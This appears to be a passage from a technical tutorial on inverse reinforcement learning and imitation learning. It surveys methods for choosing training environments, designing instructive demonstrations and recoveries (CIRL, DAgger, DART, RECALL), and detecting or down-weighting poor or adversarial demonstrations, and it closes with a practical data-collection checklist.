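Assuming the wrong temperature also adds a loss that more data cannot remove. An expert with temperature $\tau_E$ behaves like one with the assumed temperature $\tau$ and a rescaled reward. The learner infers this rescaled reward, and the policy trained on it is too random or not random enough. For small errors, the extra loss grows with $(\tau/\tau_E-1)^2$, so assuming $\tau=1$ produces about five times as much extra loss when $\tau_E$ is 0.8 as when it is 0.9.

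### Results in random environments

Villin and colleagues first ran experiments on sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, over 20 random seeds. The sets ranged from equivalent environments, where a reward learned in one works in all the others, to "arbitrarily diverse" ones, where some pairs had much in common and others little. The learner saw one demonstration per round, and the warm-up took a third of the rounds.

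When the environments were equivalent, choosing among them made no difference, and even methods that only imitate were competitive. Choosing helped most when the sets of environments were arbitrarily diverse. In those sets, the learner concentrated on environments that had a lot in common with the others and on the one that had the least in common with them.

After 100 demonstrations, every method was tested in 1,000 new environments. The table shows each method's worst loss in these tests, multiplied by 100. RIME trains a single policy to imitate demonstrations from several environments.

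| Method | Trained on a uniformly diverse set | Trained on an arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

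In the uniformly diverse sets, nearly all of the improvement over single-environment IRL came from having several environments rather than from choosing among them. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, choosing among them helped more than having several. Round-robin cut the loss from 24.4 to 19.6, and active choice cut it further to 12.6.

Cloning beat IRL in both columns when each method learned from demonstrations in only one environment. This is probably because much of a reward learned in one environment is arbitrary, and a policy optimised for that reward under new dynamics also acts on the arbitrary part. A builder who can demonstrate in only one environment therefore has a reason to keep a cloned policy as a baseline, even when the robot will work elsewhere.

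The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. The reward had 100 separate weights, so $d_U$ was probably well above the number of environments in a set, which was ten. In that case, round-robin has the better bound.

### Results in mazes

The second test used sets of 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid. The mazes in each set had different walls but the same three goals, whose rewards the learner did not know. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60. Active choice also did better than round-robin with sets of 5 and 20 mazes.

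About a third of the mazes were unsolvable, with walls blocking every goal, and the learner often chose them. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have equal value. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes yield no information. Both views make sense, because how informative a maze is depends on the model of the expert. A person who finds every goal blocked would probably stop or complain instead of wandering, and a learner whose model assumes wandering would misinterpret this. With human experts, it seems safer to exclude unsolvable environments.

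### What a builder can take from this

The proof needs the warm-up, but it did not help in practice. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, spending a third of the demonstrations on it raised the final loss on the training environments by about 15 per cent, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled the loss. The warm-up length that the theorem requires cannot be calculated without knowing the true reward, and the version that can be calculated is too loose to use. A builder therefore has to choose between a guarantee and slightly better performance. A short warm-up is a reasonable compromise because it uses few demonstrations and gives some protection against a bad early estimate.

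If the expert is available only once, the learner can choose all the environments in advance by calculating the curvatures for a reward of zero. This worked nearly as well in the random environments but did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

All the problems in these tests were small enough to list every state. The learner was given the features, the temperature and the dynamics of every candidate environment, and it had to find an optimal policy for each. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features in larger problems, but they have not tested this.

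The method also assumes that the expert has the same reward and behaves equally well in every environment. A person is more likely to overlook a short route in a rearranged room, so it helps to let the expert explore each new room before recording demonstrations.

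## Asking for instructive demonstrations and recoveries, and screening bad ones

After choosing the room and the starting state, we still have to decide what the expert should do there. Most IRL methods assume that the expert does the task as well as possible. But an expert who knows that a robot is learning from them can be more helpful, for instance by visiting a second goal or showing how to recover from a bad state. They can also give bad demonstrations, by mistake or on purpose.

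### Why the best performance need not be the best lesson

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models teaching as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is.

In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so staples are worth slightly more.

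| Person makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Making two staples scores 0.02 units more than making one of each item. But a robot running standard IRL then learns only that the person prefers staples, not by how much, so it makes 90 of them. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the two items are worth about the same, and the total is 4 units higher. Making one of each is the better demonstration whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), but an expert who ignored the robot would choose it only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

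For larger problems with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose the demonstration $\xi$ that maximises

$$\theta^\top\phi(\xi)-\eta\,\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\xi)\|^2 .$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ denotes the demonstration's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ denotes the average totals the learner would expect from someone with weights $\theta$. The first term rewards doing the task well. The second favours a single run that resembles the average of many, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

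They tested this rule on a grid with several areas of high and low reward. In one case, the ordinary expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 random rewards, with 3 or 10 features, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward ($F>962$, $p<0.0001$). The advantage was very consistent, but these statistics don't measure its size.

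Regret also depended on the learner's temperature $\tau$ and was lowest at an intermediate value. If $\tau$ is near zero, many rewards predict the same trajectory, so the teacher cannot show the learner which one is right. If $\tau$ is very high, the learner treats every choice as nearly random and learns little from any of them.

The teacher in these tests was an algorithm that knew the true weights, but there is some evidence that people can teach this way too. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes research in which IRL worked better when people gave demonstrations to show the task than when they merely did it. However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) cautions that with complicated robots, people may find it easier to do the task well than to teach it well, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

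It may be enough to ask demonstrators to keep in mind that the robot is learning from them. In the gravel example, a single chance run over the floor misleads the learner about $g$. Someone who prefers the gravel and knows the robot is learning from each run can take care to choose it every time.

### The smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how few demonstrations a perfect teacher would need. If an optimal expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, then the weights must satisfy

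$$\theta^\top\big[\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b)\big]\ge 0$$

for every other action $b$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is the discounted feature totals from taking $a$ and then following the expert's policy. The weights that satisfy these inequalities in every state are exactly those for which the expert's policy is optimal. The teacher's job is to find a few demonstrations that imply all of them.

Some demonstrations reveal far more about the reward than others. In a six-cell grid with one grey cell, a demonstration from one starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white. When the expert starts in the top right corner, it takes a longer route to avoid the grey cell, which shows that the penalty for grey is at least 2.5 times the penalty for white. That single demonstration reveals as much about the reward as the expert's whole policy.

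The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights, and the feature totals that follow each action.
2. List the inequalities, and remove the redundant ones by linear programming.
3. Generate a candidate demonstration from each starting state, and note which inequalities it implies.
4. Add the candidate that covers the most remaining inequalities, and repeat until none remain.

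On random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, the algorithm chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, and a policy learned from them lost 0.001 units of value. An earlier method, which picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of possible weights, stopped at about 8 pairs, and its policy lost 0.555 units. The earlier method also took nearly three hours, compared with one second for the new algorithm. It can stop too early because two equally good actions in the same state confine the weights to a flat surface, which has zero volume even though many weights may lie on it.

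The algorithm needs a teacher who knows the true weights, the learner's features and the dynamics, and who makes no mistakes. Anyone who could write down the weights would not need IRL, so the algorithm is more useful as a benchmark for learners that choose their own queries. On 100 random grids, value-at-risk queries came close to the teacher's sequence, so good questions can provide much of the benefit of a perfect teacher. The inequalities also suggest that, as a rule of thumb, human teachers should demonstrate choices where the right action only narrowly beats a tempting alternative, and should not show the same choice twice.

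Brown and Niekum also designed a learner that assumes the demonstrations were chosen to teach it. It favours rewards under which the demonstrations look both optimal and informative, and it learned faster than standard Bayesian IRL in a simulated ball-sorting task. Such a learner also infers things from what the teacher leaves out, which is risky with people because they may leave something out without having thought of it.

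If the demonstrations already exist, their order can matter to a learner that processes them one batch at a time. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) trained such a learner on 100 grid demonstrations, using each once. Putting those with the highest true reward first reduced the final error in feature totals from 0.053 to 0.029. A learner that chose its own order, starting with the demonstrations to which it already assigned the highest probability, did about as well without access to the true reward. The order helps with optimisation, but maximum-entropy IRL with linear rewards has a concave likelihood, so a learner that trains to convergence on the whole set would reach the same likelihood in any order.

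### Recording how the expert recovers

The most direct remedy for a cloned policy's compounding errors is to ask the expert what to do in the states that the policy reaches. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm DAgger does this in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations so far.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data and return to step 1.

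*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) notes that when an expert labels the states a learning policy visits, the labelling is tedious, a poor early policy can take a real robot into dangerous states, and the repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. Its method instead adds random noise to the expert's controls during the demonstration. If the noise pushes a gripper 1 cm off course, the expert steers it back, and the recording pairs the off-course state with the expert's intended action.

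The noise should make the expert's runs resemble those of the trained policy. Let the disagreement between policy and expert be at most 1 per step. The total disagreement on the demonstrations then differs from the total when the policy runs by at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}\,\|\,\mathbb P^{\text{noisy}}\big)},$$

where $\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}$ and $\mathbb P^{\text{noisy}}$ are the distributions of trajectories from the policy and from the noisy expert. Since the final policy doesn't exist yet, DART estimates its errors from the current one. If the current policy tends to err sideways, the noise pushes mostly sideways. DART then scales the noise to the total error that the builder expects from the final policy, and repeats the estimate after each batch of demonstrations.

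Four people used DART to train a robot to reach an object in clutter, and the robot performed on average 62 per cent better than with plain cloning. In simulated walking tasks, DART did about as well as DAgger. On a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5 per cent, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80 per cent less than the expert. Laskey and colleagues assume in their analysis that the noise doesn't change how the expert chooses actions, which may not be true of people.

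More recent theory suggests that the noise can be simpler. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, can prevent errors from compounding exponentially without querying the expert again. The proof assumes a deterministic expert who can recover from small disturbances. Noise in the actions helps because it pushes the system in the same directions as the policy's own errors would. In simulation, fixed noise performed about as well as the iterative methods on one robot and more reliably on a humanoid. This agrees with Simchowitz and colleagues' earlier result that well-spread demonstrations protect plain cloning.

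Adding noise helps less consistently when the expert's actions depend on more than the current state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested a scripted expert of this kind and found that noise improved performance only at some settings. If the policy's input includes recent history, the random pushes in that history can obscure what the expert was trying to do.

### Asking for help where the policy becomes uncertain

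Another option is to let the policy run until it seems likely to fail, then have the expert take over. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this on a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. A separate detector used the model's probabilities for its own outputs to predict when the model needed help. The researchers reset the simulator to the state the detector had flagged and recorded an expert finishing the task.

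They collected new demonstrations for the five weakest of ten tasks, and measured success over all ten.

| Extra demonstrations | How they were used | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.8% |
| From the usual starting states | Mixed with the old data | 60.2% |
| From the first uncertain state in each run | Mixed with the old data | 72.4% |
| From every uncertain state | Mixed with the old data | 68.4% |
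| From the first uncertain state in each run | Alone | 28.4% |

The demonstrations from the usual starting states covered the same tasks as the recoveries and were equal in number, so the improvement came from where the recoveries began. Asking for a recovery at every uncertain state did not help further, probably because a recovery from the first uncertain state already covers the rest of the task.

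Training on the recoveries alone made the model lose most of its earlier abilities. Its success rate on the five tasks with new data fell to 0.4 per cent, against 49.2 per cent when the old data were included. Much smaller training updates prevented most of the forgetting, but overall success then reached only 62.8 per cent. A builder should therefore keep the original demonstrations in the training data. Returning to the exact uncertain state would be harder on a physical robot than in a simulator.

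### What recoveries can do for an inferred reward

All of this evidence on recoveries comes from studies that cloned policies rather than inferring a reward. An IRL learner that practises in the environment learns how to return to familiar states, so it should need demonstrated recoveries less than a cloned policy does. If it can learn only from recordings, the results are more likely to carry over.

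Recoveries can still improve the reward itself. Suppose every demonstration passes the table on the left, so the learned reward is low on the right. If the expert starts on the right and stays on that side, the new recording contradicts the low reward. This corrects a sampling error, but a recovery in a room without gravel provides no information about $g$.

Noise also creates a problem that cloning doesn't have. Like the skids on the slippery floor, it can mislead an IRL method that matches feature totals. Suppose that $g=10$ and the expert always heads for the floor, but noise sends the robot over the gravel in one run out of ten. A learner with $\tau=1$ that matches how often the robot crosses the gravel would conclude that

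$$g=5+\log 9\approx 7.2 .$$

The learner would underestimate the penalty for gravel because it would treat accidents as choices. A sensible precaution is to apply the same noise to the learner's practice runs as to the demonstrations, so that both contain similar accidents. The alternative is to fit the reward by maximum likelihood to the intended actions. If demonstrations begin in unusual states, the learner should also practise from those states. These precautions follow from how the methods work, but the studies above did not test them.

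### How much damage bad demonstrations do

Alipanah (2025), in the University of Waterloo thesis *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, measured the effect of deliberately misleading demonstrations. In a small grid with a cliff, making 10 per cent of the 1,000 demonstrations in a data set malicious reduced the learned policy's average return about as much as making 50 per cent random. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) puts the drop at about 10 units, the same as the penalty for stepping off the cliff once.

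The effect was milder in a larger grid with four rooms, where the penalties were smaller and the robot had more time to recover from a mistake. Both tests assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the environment and the expert's demonstrations, so they are closer to a worst case than to ordinary carelessness. Honest mistakes may be more like the random demonstrations, unless all the demonstrators make the same mistake.

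Screening was least reliable in the cliff grid, where it mattered most. Alipanah trained a neural network to represent each trajectory as a point, hoping that malicious trajectories would form separate clusters. They did in the four rooms, but in the cliff grid they overlapped considerably with the expert's trajectories.

### Down-weighting suspect demonstrations

Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, in *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, give each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 and learn the weights together with the policy. The weights must add up to $M$, the number of demonstrations the builder chooses to trust. For any set of weights, the method finds the most random policy that matches the weighted feature totals. It then chooses the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible. A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the policy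 less predictable, so it gets a low weight.

The method outperformed existing ones in simulated control tasks and in teaching a robot to make tea. It is a form of cloning, although Hussein and colleagues say it can be generalised to maximum-entropy IRL.

The method can discard good demonstrations because unusual ones are not always bad. Suppose that nine demonstrations pass the table on the left and one on the right, and the builder sets $M=9$. Dropping the one on the right reduces the entropy of that choice from 0.33 to 0, so the method discards it. But if the expert passes on the right one time in ten, the method has removed the only evidence of this. Similarly, if most demonstrators overlook the short route over the gravel, the person who takes it will look like the outlier. It is therefore safer to ask about recordings with low weights than to delete them automatically.

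### Learning when nobody is optimal

An older approach keeps the poor demonstrations and ranks them. Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2019. It trains a reward $r$ so that better demonstrations have higher totals, with the probability that demonstration $i$ is better than $j$ given by

$$\frac{e^{r(\xi_i)}}{e^{r(\xi_i)}+e^{r(\xi_j)}} .$$

A policy trained on this reward can outperform the best demonstrator because the reward captures what separates good runs from bad ones. But Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that such methods need a strict ranking, so they don't apply when people are equally good overall but have different strengths.

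Kim and colleagues instead ask for an upper limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best policy. They keep every reward $r$ for which

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for all }k,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the value of a policy under $r$, and $\pi_k$ is the demonstrator's policy. Each new demonstrator can rule out rewards but never bring any back.

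In the gravel example, suppose one person always takes the six-step floor route. That route falls short of the best one by 4 if $g=1$, by 2 if $g=3$, and not at all if $g=10$.

| Limit on the shortfall | Values of $g$ that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 and 10 |
| 4 | 1, 3 and 10 |

A Boltzmann-rational model would become nearly certain of $g=10$ after two such runs. A limit of 4 keeps all three values, which is the right conclusion if the person may have overlooked the gravel route. If a second person, known to be optimal, crosses the gravel, this rules out $g=10$. If the first limit had been 0, no value would now remain, and the builder would know that something was wrong. With a limit of 2, the builder would get no such warning, even if the true value were 1.

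The approach works best when the demonstrators have complementary knowledge. In one test, a 20-by-20 grid had 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it barely changed (0.564 to 0.550).

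They also trained a small language model on responses from five simulated demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. In 75 per cent of comparisons, the learned model ranked the correct response above one with at most one wrong tool call. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent across one to five demonstrators, worse than chance, because it learned to favour the demonstrators' frequent mistakes.

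The main difficulty is choosing the limits, which can exclude the true reward if too tight and rule out very little if too loose. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. From the rewards that remain, they pick the one that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

### A collection checklist, cheapest steps first

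1. Tell the demonstrators that the robot is learning from them, and make sure they know every available route and option. Ask them to vary their runs instead of repeating the same good one.
2. Save who gave each demonstration, where it started, and both the intended and the executed actions. Ask the demonstrator straight away about any mistakes and how costly they were, since they may not remember later.
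3. Retrain without each person's demonstrations in turn. If the policy changes a lot, look at that person's recordings and ask about the unusual ones before removing any.
4. Start some demonstrations from awkward but safe positions, such as the less popular side of the table.
5. If the policy is cloned or the learner cannot practise, add a little noise to some of the runs. Reduce it if the expert struggles to finish the task.
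6. Run the current policy and have the expert take over where it first becomes uncertain. Train on these recoveries together with the earlier demonstrations.
7. Recruit people who are good at different parts of the task, and set generous limits on how far each may fall short.
8. Use repeated rounds of labelling, as in DAgger, only if the policy still fails and can make mistakes safely, for example in a simulator.
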